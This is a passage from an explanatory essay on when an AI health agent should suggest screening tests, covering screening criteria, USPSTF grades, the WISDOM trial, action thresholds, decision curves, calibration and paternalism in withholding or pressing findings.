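10. The search for cases continues over time instead of happening once.

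Wilson and Jungner considered the criteria especially important for public health agencies, where they thought the pitfalls might be more numerous than for a personal physician. For this purpose, an agent is closer to an agency than to a physician, even though it converses with one user at a time, because the same software applies the same cut-offs to millions of people. An agent also has to send the user to somebody else for treatment, whereas a family doctor who takes the blood pressure of a patient who came in about a sore knee can deal with a high reading.

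Read literally, the ten criteria don't require screening to do more good than harm, but later lists do. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) reviewed more than 50 lists from the previous 40 years. The newer lists also called for scientific evidence that the whole programme works, informed choice, fair access for everyone in the target group, quality control, and an evaluation planned from the outset.

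*Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) condensed 367 principles from 41 lists into 12. Half of the 12 concern how a programme runs, compared with three of the original ten. The researchers then asked screening experts to rate the 12, and none could name a missing principle. But only 18 of the 56 invited experts took part, and 12 of those stayed for the second round.

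The lists of criteria help people ask the right questions, but someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough. Andermann and colleagues quote a complaint that national policies on newborn screening differ widely even though everyone claims to follow Wilson and Jungner's criteria.

### How screening bodies reach a verdict

In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) makes that judgement. It commissions a systematic review, publishes a draft for public comment and then ratifies a final grade. The grade reflects both the size of the net benefit and the panel's certainty about it. An A, for example, requires high certainty that the net benefit is substantial, and a D requires at least moderate certainty that there is no net benefit or that the harms outweigh the benefits.

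The absence of trials doesn't always lead to an I, for insufficient evidence. In 2017 the panel considered thyroid cancer screening for adults without symptoms. Its reviewers examined 67 studies, and according to CancerNetwork's *USPSTF recommends against screening thyroid cancer asymptomatic adults*, none of fair or good quality had directly tested the benefit. The ASCO Post's *US Preventive Services Task Force Recommends Against Screening for Thyroid Cancer* reports that the panel still gave a D and judged the net benefit to be negative. It could do so because thyroid cancer kills few people, which limits the possible benefit, and the harms of surgery are well documented.

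The UK National Screening Committee uses 20 criteria covering the condition, the test, the intervention, the programme and its implementation. It also considers cost, and used an economic model in its decision on prostate cancer screening. The American panel keeps cost out of its grades because most insurers must cover a service graded A or B without charging the patient.

The two bodies also answer slightly different questions. The British committee decides whether the health service should invite a group of people for a test. Its advice against inviting all men for PSA tests doesn't stop a man from asking his doctor for one. An agent in Britain therefore shouldn't treat this advice as proof that the test is wrong for every man, but the advice is a good reason not to bring up the test with men at ordinary risk.

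An agent that relies on official grades also depends on the independence of the task force that issues them, which is now in question in the United States. In June 2025 the Supreme Court affirmed the health secretary's authority over the task force. The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has since removed its chair and vice chair, and in September 2026 he named eight new members, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026).

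In November, the new panel held the first meeting since March 2025 to consider recommendations. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that members still asked the central question of whether a service does more good than harm for people without symptoms. But some members said that health department officials had edited the panel's advice on cervical screening. Three outside experts, all with advisory ties to drug companies, made a case for expanding screening without an independent evidence review.

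Earlier panels issued most of the existing grades, so none of this makes them wrong. But it does mean a developer shouldn't have an agent adopt every new grade automatically. The agent could note the date of each recommendation and compare it with advice from other countries, and a person could review any sudden change.

### A blood pressure check and a thyroid scan

Suppose an agent asks a 50-year-old with no known blood pressure problem to have a cuff reading taken, and tells a healthy 35-year-old to consider a thyroid ultrasound. The table applies Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria, and the later requirement that benefit exceed harm, to both suggestions. The figure for high blood pressure comes from *Screening for Hypertension in Adults* (2021), and the death rate for thyroid cancer comes from the USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* on that disease.

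| Criterion | Blood pressure check at 50 | Thyroid ultrasound at 35 | Can the agent check this from published guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Yes, about 45% of US adults have hypertension | Doubtful, with about 0.5 deaths per 100,000 people a year | Yes |
| Accepted treatment | Yes, mostly cheap tablets | Yes, surgery | Yes |
| Facilities available | Usually | Usually | No, it depends on where the user lives |
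| Recognisable early stage | Yes, often lasting years | Yes, but many of these tumours never progress | Yes |
| Suitable test | Yes, with readings outside the clinic to confirm | Unclear, with too little evidence on accuracy | Yes |
| Acceptable test | Yes | Yes | Partly, but it should ask the user |
| Development understood | Yes | No, doctors can't reliably tell which small tumours will grow | Yes |
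| Agreement on whom to treat | Mostly, though guidelines differ on the threshold | Disputed for the smallest tumours | Yes |
| Reasonable cost | Yes | No, a cheap scan can lead to costly surgery | Partly, because prices and insurance vary |
| Continuing process | Yes, with regular checks | No established schedule | Partly, since it can send reminders but not provide the care |
| More good than harm | Yes, grade A | No, grade D | Yes |

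The blood pressure check easily meets the criteria. The task force found convincing evidence that screening and treatment substantially reduce heart attacks, strokes and similar events, as Physician's Weekly reports, and it considered the harms minor, according to Healio's *USPSTF reaffirms endorsement of hypertension screening in adults* (2021). It also tells doctors to confirm a high reading with measurements outside the clinic before starting treatment, and an agent could help the user take those measurements.

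The thyroid scan meets more of the original ten criteria than its poor record would suggest. Thyroid cancer has an early stage and an accepted treatment, the test is painless, and care is usually available. An enthusiast could argue that the scan meets several other criteria too, since cancer sounds important and the scan is cheap. The Korean doctors who scanned healthy necks could have made that argument in good faith. Only the criterion in the last row, which Wilson and Jungner did not include, clearly rules the scan out.

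The D grade alone would not rule out screening if the 35-year-old had an unusually high risk of thyroid cancer. The USPSTF's *Clinical Summary* lists childhood radiation to the head and neck, a parent or sibling with thyroid cancer, and certain genetic conditions as risk factors. An agent might find childhood radiotherapy in an old record that the user's current doctor has never seen, which would be a good reason to suggest talking to the doctor.

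ThyCa, a group for people with thyroid cancer, accepts most of this but strongly objects to the panel's advice against checking healthy people's necks for lumps by touch. It points out that symptoms such as voice changes and trouble breathing appear late. This is a fair worry for the few people with aggressive tumours, but the objection depends on earlier detection leading to a better outcome, and the panel's reviewers found no good study that tested this.

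An agent could look up most of the table's entries, although current models often misreport services with an I grade. Local conditions are harder to look up. Dobrow and colleagues note that evidence on how well programmes run is much less developed than evidence on diseases and tests, and depends more on the setting. A test that meets every medical criterion may still achieve nothing if no one follows it up, and the agent can't learn from a published guideline whether the user's clinic has appointments this month or whether anyone there will act on a high reading.

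Two of the newer criteria, fair access and planned evaluation, apply to the agent as a whole. Fair access is a problem for a product that requires a subscription and an expensive watch, because it will mostly reach people who already see doctors when they need to. For planned evaluation, the developer would have to decide before launch which outcomes to count and then follow users long enough to count them.

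### The case for looser rules

A national programme may have little more than a person's age and sex to go on, so it sends the same invitation to everyone of that age and sex. An agent may have the user's family history, past scans and genetic data, so critics of the criteria can reasonably ask why it should give everyone the same advice. Even the USPSTF's *Screening for Hypertension in Adults* (2021) tells clinicians to fit each decision to the patient.

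The criteria require a clearly defined target group, and risk can define that group as well as age can. Lung screening programmes select heavy smokers, and the British committee supports PSA tests for certain men with a BRCA2 variant. But the criteria rule out treating a high risk of disease as proof that a test will help. The runner has a parent who had lung cancer, but no trial has shown that people like her benefit from a chest scan.

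The American WISDOM trial tested whether personal risk could replace age in guiding breast screening. In *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to either yearly mammograms or a schedule based on their genes, breast density and medical history.

| Risk group | Share of women in the risk-based arm | Advice | Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year |
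|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | A mammogram or MRI scan every six months, alternating | 1,279 |
| Elevated | 8% | A mammogram every year | 428 |
| Average | 63% | A mammogram every two years | 233 |
| Lowest, all under 50 | 27% | No screening until 50 or until risk rises | 169 |

Women in the risk model's highest group developed invasive cancer more than seven times as often as those in the lowest. Genetic tests also found women whom a question about relatives would have missed, since 30% of the participants with a high-risk variant had reported no family history of breast cancer.

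After about five years, doctors had found 21 cancers at stage IIB or later (large tumours or ones that have spread) in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group. The trial's main safety test was whether the risk-based approach led to at most 50 extra cases of these cancers per 100,000 women a year, and the approach met that limit. The limit was generous, since the annual group's entire rate was 48, but the result would also have met a much stricter one. The data are consistent with anything from 40 fewer cases to 4 more per 100,000 women a year. Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, writes that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers, but a difference of ten cases could easily be chance.

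A bigger problem is that the two groups received similar care. The trial recorded about 47 mammograms per 100 women a year in the "annual" group and 43 in the risk-based group, so both averaged roughly one every two years. Missing reports may have lowered both figures. Depending on the group, 45% to 60% of women followed their assigned schedule in the early years, and only 20% to 30% did later. The trial was therefore a weak test of whether the two schedules lead to different results. Springer Medicine quotes an editorial by Nancy Baxter and Kelly-Anne Phillips, who say the trial increases confidence that risk-based screening is safe but leaves its effectiveness uncertain.

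The trial also failed to reduce biopsies, its other main goal. Women in the risk-based group had 1,029 biopsies, compared with 943 in the annual group, and about 50% more MRI scans. Many women in the lower-risk groups had more mammograms than the plan recommended. Esserman and colleagues report that both women and health professionals were reluctant to screen less. This is a warning for developers, because WISDOM delivered its advice much as an agent would, by contacting women directly through a website. If high-risk users accept extra tests while low-risk users ignore advice to have fewer, an agent that personalises its suggestions will increase total testing.

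*Five-Year Absolute Risk-Based and Age-Based Breast Cancer Screening*, a modelling study from January 2026, estimated that risk-based schedules would bring at least as much benefit as age-based ones, with fewer false alarms, but models can't show whether people will follow the schedules. Better evidence may come from MyPeBS, a European trial that has randomised 53,143 women, according to CORDIS, and should report in 2027.

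Critics also fear that strict criteria would block useful discoveries. A new pattern in sensor data can't have decades of trial results behind it, and some people may die of a disease that the pattern could have revealed. But the criteria restrict only what a developer offers routinely, so it can still invite users to join a trial. WISDOM enrolled its participants online and mailed them genetic test kits, and recruitment took six and a half years. A company with millions of users could probably recruit much faster.

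### Proven services that people have missed

An agent can be useful by suggesting preventive care that trials already support, because many people haven't had it. At 45, the runner is old enough for several services that the task force recommends, including bowel cancer screening (from age 45), a mammogram every two years (from age 40), regular cervical screening and a blood pressure check. The agent needs only her age, her history and today's date to work out which are due. If her records show no bowel test, the agent has a much better reason to suggest one than to suggest a chest scan.

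A simple reminder to check blood pressure could find slightly more cases of hypertension than a smartwatch. Among 1,000 Americans aged 60 or over with no known blood pressure problem, about 450 have hypertension, and Apple's watch feature would flag about 185 of them. If an agent instead reminded all 1,000 to use a cuff and 42% did so, their readings would find about 189 cases, assuming that those who responded were as likely to have hypertension as the rest. This would require 420 people to take readings, compared with the 227 who would get a watch notice. But a cuff and a few days of readings are a small burden, and the agent could also remind people who don't own an Apple Watch.

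Reminders about recommended tests can also cause problems. The agent's records may lack a smear test done at another clinic, so it should ask about earlier tests before telling someone that one is overdue. Sending many colonoscopy reminders at once could lengthen the queue for patients who need the test because they are bleeding, since the agent can't add appointments. Recommended tests can still cause harm, so a mammogram reminder should explain the risk of overdiagnosis and include an option to turn off further reminders.

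## When should an agent speak, wait or stay silent?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker can never expect to be worse off for getting free information. The runner's watch already records her heart rate, and analysing the data takes almost no computing, so Good's result seems to imply that the agent should analyse everything and tell her what it finds.

The proof depends on the fact that someone who learns something new can still do what they would have done without it. They change course only if the news makes another option look better, so on average they do at least as well as before. If *a* stands for the options, *e* for what the person might learn and *U* for how well things turn out,

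$$E_e\big[\max_a E(U_a \mid e)\big] \ge \max_a E(U_a)$$

The left side is the average result of learning before choosing, and the right side is the result of choosing straight away. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes an earlier version of the argument by the statistician Leonard Savage: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

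### Where the theorem fails in medicine

The objection that medical information isn't free, because scans and biopsies follow it, doesn't by itself defeat the theorem. Follow-up causes harm and expense only if somebody acts on the information. An ideal person who learned that her heart rate had risen by six beats a minute would recognise this as weak evidence and do nothing, so she would be no worse off.

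People act on evidence that doesn't justify it. Suppose a free check covers 10,000 people, ten of whom have a disease, and flags nine of the ten along with 500 healthy people. Assume that finding a case adds 20 units of health and that needless follow-up does a healthy person one unit of harm. If everyone flagged has follow-up, the group gains 180 units and loses 500, whereas it loses nothing if they all ignore the flags. Fewer than 2% of the flagged people have the disease, so ignoring the flags is the right choice, but many people would find that hard. Even doctors do, as Ganguli's survey of cascades showed, and patients often expect too much from tests. *Can you un-ring the bell?* cites studies from the United States, Europe and New Zealand in which most people greatly overestimated how far mammography and PSA tests reduce deaths.

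Information can also harm someone who doesn't act on it. A woman who learns that she may have a tumour can't choose to forget it, and her worry is a harm even if she declines every test. Good news can bring relief, but the theorem leaves out both worry and relief because it measures the value of information only by how much it improves decisions.

Other people may also respond to what a person knows. Wheeler describes a game in which two players each receive a payoff of 2 when neither knows the true state of the world. If one player learns the state for free and the other knows this, the other changes strategy and the informed player gets at most 1.5. Similarly, an insurance applicant who has to disclose a suspicious finding may pay more for cover than one who never had the scan.

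These problems arise only when a result leaves the software. An agent can keep analysing data without setting off a cascade if it reliably ignores weak evidence, so it needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before it does anything the user will notice.

### The action threshold

Doctors often have to act on a suspicion. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who isn't sure that bacteria are causing a patient's sore throat, but who may prescribe antibiotics if she thinks a streptococcal infection is likely enough. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how likely a disease must be to justify treating it.

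Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the rule from four possible outcomes, since the doctor either acts or doesn't, and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. The benefit *B* is how much better off a sick person is if the doctor acts. The harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy person is if the doctor acts. If *p* is the probability of disease, acting gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*H*. The gain is larger when

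$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

With *B* = 20 and *H* = 1, the action threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A doctor who uses this threshold is willing to act on up to 20 healthy people to reach one sick person.

"Acting" can mean anything from sending a message to removing a kidney, and each action has its own benefit and harm. The harm of a message has to include the harm from what users tend to do after reading it. If many of them then have scans, the harm is much greater than a moment's annoyance, even if the message never mentions a scan.

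The basic rule treats every correct diagnosis as a benefit, so it has to change when some diagnoses are overdiagnoses. Suppose a share *o* of the true cases would never have caused trouble, and that each of those people loses 5 units through needless treatment. The average benefit of acting on a true case is then 20(1 − *o*) − 5*o*, and the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{1}{20(1-o) - 5o + 1}$$

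| Share of true cases overdiagnosed | Average benefit per true case | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 16.25 | 5.8% |
| 25% | 13.75 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 11.8% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 28.6% |
| 80% or more | 0 or less | None |

At 80%, the losses of the overdiagnosed cancel out the gains of everyone else. Even a test that is never wrong would then do no net good, so no improvement in the accuracy of a test, such as a thyroid scan, can justify acting.

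As the share of overdiagnosed cases grows, the threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast. In this example, it makes little difference whether the share is 15% or 25%, roughly the range disputed for screen-detected breast cancer. For prostate cancer, where the British screening committee estimated that up to 20 of 28 diagnoses are overdiagnoses, a modest error in the estimate could change the decision. Real thresholds depend on the actual benefits and harms, which will differ from the invented values of 20, 5 and 1.

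Developers also have to define *p* carefully. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the benefits and harms. If a model predicts any cancer that a pathologist would confirm, developers should adjust the benefit for overdiagnosis. If it predicts only cancers that would cause harm, *p* already excludes the harmless ones, and developers should count treating them as a harm.

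For drugs that prevent an event such as a stroke, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold differently, dividing the added risk of harm from treatment by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. In the ARTESiA trial, apixaban prevented about a third of strokes and clots and caused about 0.8 extra major bleeds per 100 people a year. If a bleed were as bad as a stroke, the drug would be worth taking only above a yearly stroke risk of about 2.4%. For a patient who considers a bleed half as bad, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. Doctors usually start treatment at a yearly risk of 2%, which is between these two thresholds.

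Few doctors calculate such thresholds in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the calculated thresholds have usually looked implausibly far from what doctors do. Software developers have less excuse for skipping the calculation, because any program that sends alerts has a cut-off, whether or not somebody chose it carefully.

### Comparing alert policies

Once a developer has a threshold, it can compare ways of sending alerts by their net benefit. This measure counts the sick people a policy alerts and subtracts the healthy ones, weighted by how much a false alarm matters relative to a missed case:

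$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where *n* is the number of people and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the action threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to profit, with true positives as the income, false positives as the spending and the threshold as the exchange rate.

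Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have a disease. With an eager policy, the agent alerts 90 of them and 495 healthy users. With a strict policy, it alerts 70 of them and 99 healthy users. The table shows each policy's net benefit per 10,000 users, where one unit is the benefit of alerting one sick person with no false alarms.

| Threshold | Alert everyone | Eager policy | Strict policy | Alert nobody |
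|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 85 | 69 | 0 |
| 4.8% | −395 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 11.8% | −1,220 | 24 | 57 | 0 |
| 28.6% | −3,860 | −108 | 30 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these numbers, with the threshold along the bottom and one line for each policy. The eager policy is better at low thresholds, the two are about equal at 4.8%, and the strict policy is better above that. At 28.6%, the eager policy is worse than sending no alerts. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't show which policy is better at a given threshold, because they don't reflect how bad each kind of error is.

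If the check itself is a burden, its harm also has to be subtracted from the total. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one true case. If the answer is 500, each person tested reduces the total by 1/500 of a true positive. By this measure, the harm to users is close to zero for background analysis of watch data and much larger for a CT scan.

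Vickers, Sud and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence*, extend the idea to overdiagnosis. They take the deaths a programme prevents and subtract both the overdiagnoses and the people screened, each at its own exchange rate. In an example based on PSA screening, 1,000 men have the test, which prevents 10 deaths and causes 40 overdiagnoses. If one death is as bad as 10 overdiagnoses or 500 screenings, the net benefit is

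$$10 - \frac{40}{10} - \frac{1000}{500} = 4$$

so the programme is worth as much as preventing four deaths with no harm to anyone.

Whether testing only high-risk men improves this figure depends on what the risk score predicts. If it predicts prostate cancer in general, testing the top third reduces the net benefit from 4 to 3.4, because the lost benefit outweighs the avoided harm. If it predicts death from prostate cancer better than it predicts diagnosis, testing the top third raises the net benefit to 5.6. An agent trained to predict who will receive a diagnosis will therefore tend to send people for tests without reducing the proportion of overdiagnoses. Its developer should train it on deaths or advanced disease where enough data exist.

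The same paper estimates that CT screening for lung cancer has a net benefit of −1.2 per 1,000 if doctors scan everyone who has ever smoked, and a slightly positive one if they scan only the 10% at highest risk. The exchange rates are the researchers' own opinions, and the researchers assume far more overdiagnosis than the American lung trial found after long follow-up. But even with no overdiagnosis, their figures would give a net benefit of only about 0.1.

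### Analysing, telling, testing and treating

An agent that finds a possible problem must decide whether to run a further analysis, tell the user, suggest a test, or book an appointment. A probability that the problem is real may be high enough to justify one of these steps but far too low to justify the next.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does.

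If the doctor will treat everyone who tests positive, and the test itself costs each person *t*, testing becomes better than doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{(1-\text{specificity}) \times H + t}{\text{sensitivity} \times B + (1-\text{specificity}) \times H}$$

If the benefit is still 20 and the harm 1, and the test has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a burden of 0.1 units per person, the testing threshold is 0.8%. A similar comparison between testing and treating everyone gives an upper threshold of 29%, above which treating everyone is better than testing.

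If the test is free, the testing threshold falls only to 0.28%. For anyone whose risk is below that, even a positive result leaves the probability of disease under the 4.8% needed to act. Good's theorem assumes an ideal person, who would ignore that result, but a person who follows up every positive would be worse off on average. The free test at the start of this section did harm because the risk was only 0.1%, or ten cases in 10,000.

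An agent shouldn't look for disease just because looking is easy. If no result could justify a next step, running the analysis has no benefit, and somebody might act on the output. If a result might matter, the agent can run the analysis but report the result only if the probability of disease is high enough. Suggesting a test requires a higher probability than asking a question, because a test can lead to further tests and treatment. Booking the test requires an even stronger case, because it removes a point at which the user might have decided against it.

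### Choosing among the options

Between silence and a recommendation for a scan, there are several cheaper ways to respond.

| Option | What it adds | Burden on the user | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck quietly | Removes passing errors | Hardly any | The signal is weak and the disease is slow |
| Wait until a set date | Shows whether the change lasts | A delay | More data today would add little |
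| Ask about symptoms | Facts the sensors can't record | Some attention, perhaps some worry | The answer could change the next step |
| Raise it at the next visit | A doctor's examination and judgement | Part of an appointment | The change lasts but isn't urgent |
| Warn urgently | Immediate help | Alarm, perhaps an emergency visit | A delay could kill or disable |

In general, an agent should start with the least burdensome option that could settle the matter and go further only if the answer leaves a reason to. The order changes when delay is dangerous. Suppose waiting would cost a sick person a share *d* of the benefit of acting, and would spare a share *r* of healthy people because their readings return to normal. Waiting is then better than acting at once when

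$$(1-p) \times r \times H > p \times d \times B$$

Suppose the runner's chance of having lung cancer is 1 in 1,000, given her parent's illness and the changes in her heart rate and breathing. The agent shouldn't suggest a scan. At that probability, a scan is worthwhile only if finding a cancer would help her at least 999 times as much as a needless scan would hurt her. In their illustration, Vickers and colleagues would accept about 350 lung scans to prevent one death. Doctors would have to scan 1,000 women like her to find one cancer, and more to prevent a death, because CT screening prevented only about a fifth of lung cancer deaths in the American trial.

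The agent can still recheck the readings. Suppose half of such changes disappear within two weeks, and a two-week delay reduces the benefit of finding a cancer by 1%. With the earlier values, waiting prevents an average of 0.5 units of needless harm and loses 0.0002 units of benefit. The agent should say nothing for two weeks, check whether the watch strap is loose or the software changed recently, and then compare the readings again.

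If her heart rate is still high, the chance of cancer has risen to about 1 in 500, assuming that a change caused by cancer would have lasted. The agent could ask her whether anything has changed recently, such as her training, her medicines or how she feels. It shouldn't ask whether she is worried about lung cancer, because that could cause the alarm it is trying to avoid. If she says she has stopped running because of a sore knee, that probably explains her heart rate, and the agent can stop asking.

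Suppose she says that she has been coughing up blood, and that this answer is 30 times as common in people with lung cancer as in others. Her probability of lung cancer rises from about 0.2% to 5.7%, above the 4.8% threshold. Coughing up blood also needs an explanation whatever her watch shows, so the agent should tell her to see a doctor promptly.

Suppose instead that she feels fine and can think of no reason. Feeling fine lowers the chance of lung cancer only a little, because early tumours often cause no symptoms. Other causes, such as anaemia or an overactive thyroid, are more likely, and a doctor can look for them with an examination and perhaps a blood test. The agent can add the heart rate to a list for her next appointment. If she has no appointment, the agent should set a date to check it again so that it isn't forgotten.

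An urgent warning would make sense only if the facts were very different. Suppose she had crushing chest pain and a 10% chance of a heart attack, and waiting would lose half the benefit of treatment. Even if half of such pains pass on their own, waiting would gain 0.45 units on average and lose 1, so the agent should tell her to call an ambulance at once.

Current language models may not be good at judging when to speak. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave existing models recordings of everyday scenes and asked them to decide when a person needed help. The models often offered unnecessary help and failed to notice when the person needed help. The researchers then built an assistant for smart glasses that keeps low-power sensors running and uses the camera more often only when other cues justify it. It made up to 20.5% fewer false detections than earlier systems. The same approach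 could work for health, but the assistant mostly helped with tasks such as checking bus times and shopping, where a needless message wastes only a moment.

### People value the outcomes differently

The calculations above depend on numbers such as 20 and 5, and nobody knows the right ones. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers try to measure them. In a "standard gamble," a person chooses between living in poor health for certain and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The researcher changes the odds until the person has no preference. These interviews take a long time, and the answers can depend on how the researcher words the question.

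Studies differ widely on how many false positives people would accept to save one life. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants would accept 205 extra false positives. That paper cites a breast cancer study in which the figure was about 48, and another in which 37% of women would tolerate 10,000. Some of the gap comes from the different cancers and survey methods, but it is too wide for a developer to treat an average as everyone's preference.

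People may also not understand what they are being asked to accept. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a survey in which 50% to 57% of women said they would always attend screening, even if it overdiagnosed six women for each death it prevented. Only 33% of participants could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis.

Thresholds remain useful because a decision seldom requires exact values. The eager alert policy alerts 20 more sick people than the strict one, and 396 more healthy people. Choosing between them requires knowing only whether a user would accept about 20 false alarms to find one more case. A developer can set a cautious default and ask users that question. Some decisions, such as calling for help when someone stops breathing, are the same under any plausible values. When reasonable values lead to opposite decisions, the agent should explain the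 choice to the user instead of presenting one answer as medical fact.

### A missed cancer feels worse than an overdiagnosis

If the agent stays silent and the runner later turns out to have cancer, she and her doctor will know what went wrong. But she will probably believe the agent saved her life if it sends her for a scan that leads to an overdiagnosis. *Why is prostate cancer screening so common* (Ransohoff, McNaughton Collins and Fowler, 2002) describes PSA screening as "a system without negative feedback."

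Regret can lead doctors to depart from guidelines they know. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a study by Hemmerich and colleagues of physicians who had a patient die during "watchful waiting" for a small aneurysm in the aorta, the body's main artery. With later patients, these physicians brought surgery forward, even against the guidelines.

The effect on a threshold can be large. If half of true cases are overdiagnosed, the threshold in the earlier example is 11.8%. But if every overdiagnosed patient seems to have been cured, people will credit the test with the full benefit in every case, and the threshold will seem to be 4.8%. If a missed cancer also feels five times as bad as it is, the apparent threshold falls to about 1%.

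Some of this regret should count. A person who dreads a missed cancer more than an unnecessary operation isn't making a mistake, and a lower threshold may suit them. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* accounts for this preference using the share of the possible benefit a person could bear to lose if not treating turned out to be wrong. If expected regret grows in proportion to the probability of disease, someone who could bear to lose 1% of the benefit should be comfortable with silence at any probability below 1%. But regret shouldn't count when it depends on mistaking an overdiagnosis for a cure. Developers can partly correct for that mistake by using overdiagnosis rates from trials.

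### Probabilities can be wrong in a new population

A threshold is useful only if the probability the agent compares with it is roughly right. A model can rank people well by risk and still get every probability wrong. Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide illustrates this by dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks the men equally well, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and decide against a biopsy. In a real example from *Decision curve analysis*, one of two prostate models ranked men better but was somewhat miscalibrated.

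Health agents are especially prone to this problem because most medical data come from patients. Suppose a company trains a model on data from a clinic where 30% of people have the disease, and uses it on apparently healthy people, 1% of whom have it. Even if the disease looks the same in both groups, a person to whom the model gives a 50% probability has an actual risk of about 2.3%. The agent would suggest a test even though that risk is well below its own 4.8% threshold.

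A company can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is among its users, but the correction won't last. Yu and colleagues point out that medical practice and populations change, and people's values can too, so developers have to keep checking predictions against what happens. This is hard for an agent that stays silent about most people, because few of them will have a test that shows whether they had the disease.

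When the probability is uncertain, the agent should use a range. It can stay silent if the whole range is below the threshold and act if the whole range is above it. If the threshold lies inside the range, a quick question or a recheck is a better next step than a scan. The runner's estimated probability of 1 in 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but even 1 in 100 is below the 4.8% threshold.

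### Thresholds can hide value judgements

The choice to treat a missed case as 20 times worse than a false alarm is a value judgement, even though the resulting threshold of 4.8% looks like a scientific result. A user who sees only "no action needed" can't tell that somebody made that judgement.

A model given no threshold still applies one implicitly. When Liu and colleagues didn't tell their four models how to weigh missed cases against false alarms, the models labelled 51% to 72% of the women who stayed healthy as being at high risk of diabetes, as if missing a case were much worse than a false alarm. Such tendencies can come from training on ratings by people the user has never met. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early model trained this way.

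An explicit threshold at least lets people see the judgement and disagree with it. A developer could have the model estimate the probability and have ordinary software compare it with a threshold, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested usually failed to apply stated penalties correctly. The developer could also publish each threshold as a ratio, such as 20 healthy people alarmed for each sick person found, along with the overdiagnosis rate used to set it. Users, doctors and regulators could then debate whose values the threshold should reflect.

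## May an agent look, persuade or withhold without asking?

Philosophers define paternalism as interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A health agent can do this by pressing a test on a user who doesn't want it, or by hiding a finding to spare the user worry. A developer with a good action threshold knows when a message would probably help, but not whether the user has agreed to receive it.

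Soft paternalism interferes only when a person isn't choosing freely or has the facts wrong. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides a choice even when the person understands the risk and chooses freely.

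| | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a test | A user tries to cancel a bowel test because she thinks it means surgery. The agent holds the cancellation until she has read a correction. | She understands the test and declines it. The agent keeps asking, or books it anyway. |
| Withholding a finding | She asks for her results at 3 a.m. during a panic attack. The agent keeps a non-urgent one until morning. | She has asked to see everything. The agent leaves out a lung nodule because it predicts she will worry. |

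One reason for an agent to stay silent about a weak signal is that people often follow up evidence they would do better to ignore. That reason is paternalistic, even if it is sound. The agent can make its silence less paternalistic by keeping a log of what it checked and what it left out, which the user can open at any time, and by answering truthfully when she asks. Mathur's *From Fitbit to notification fatigue* describes a proposal for AI "guardians" that would filter health alerts to reduce anxiety, and whose proponents also want users to understand what the software suppresses and why.

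### Three views on telling people

Supporters of full disclosure argue that the findings concern the user's own body and that only she knows what she would do with them. She might change her insurance, her job or her plans for children because of a result that a doctor considers useless. But constant monitoring produces many false alerts, and sending all of them would make the few that matter easy to miss. A log that she can open at any time lets her see every finding without being interrupted.

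Others defend a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to the health information collected about them, but also requires doctors to respect a wish not to receive it. For example, most adults with a parent affected by Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, have declined the genetic test, which could show that they will fall ill but not how to prevent it. Some philosophers object that people cannot run their own lives while ignorant of the facts, but a person can know roughly what is at stake and still choose not to learn the result. The right is harder to defend when doctors could cure the disease or when somebody else is at risk.

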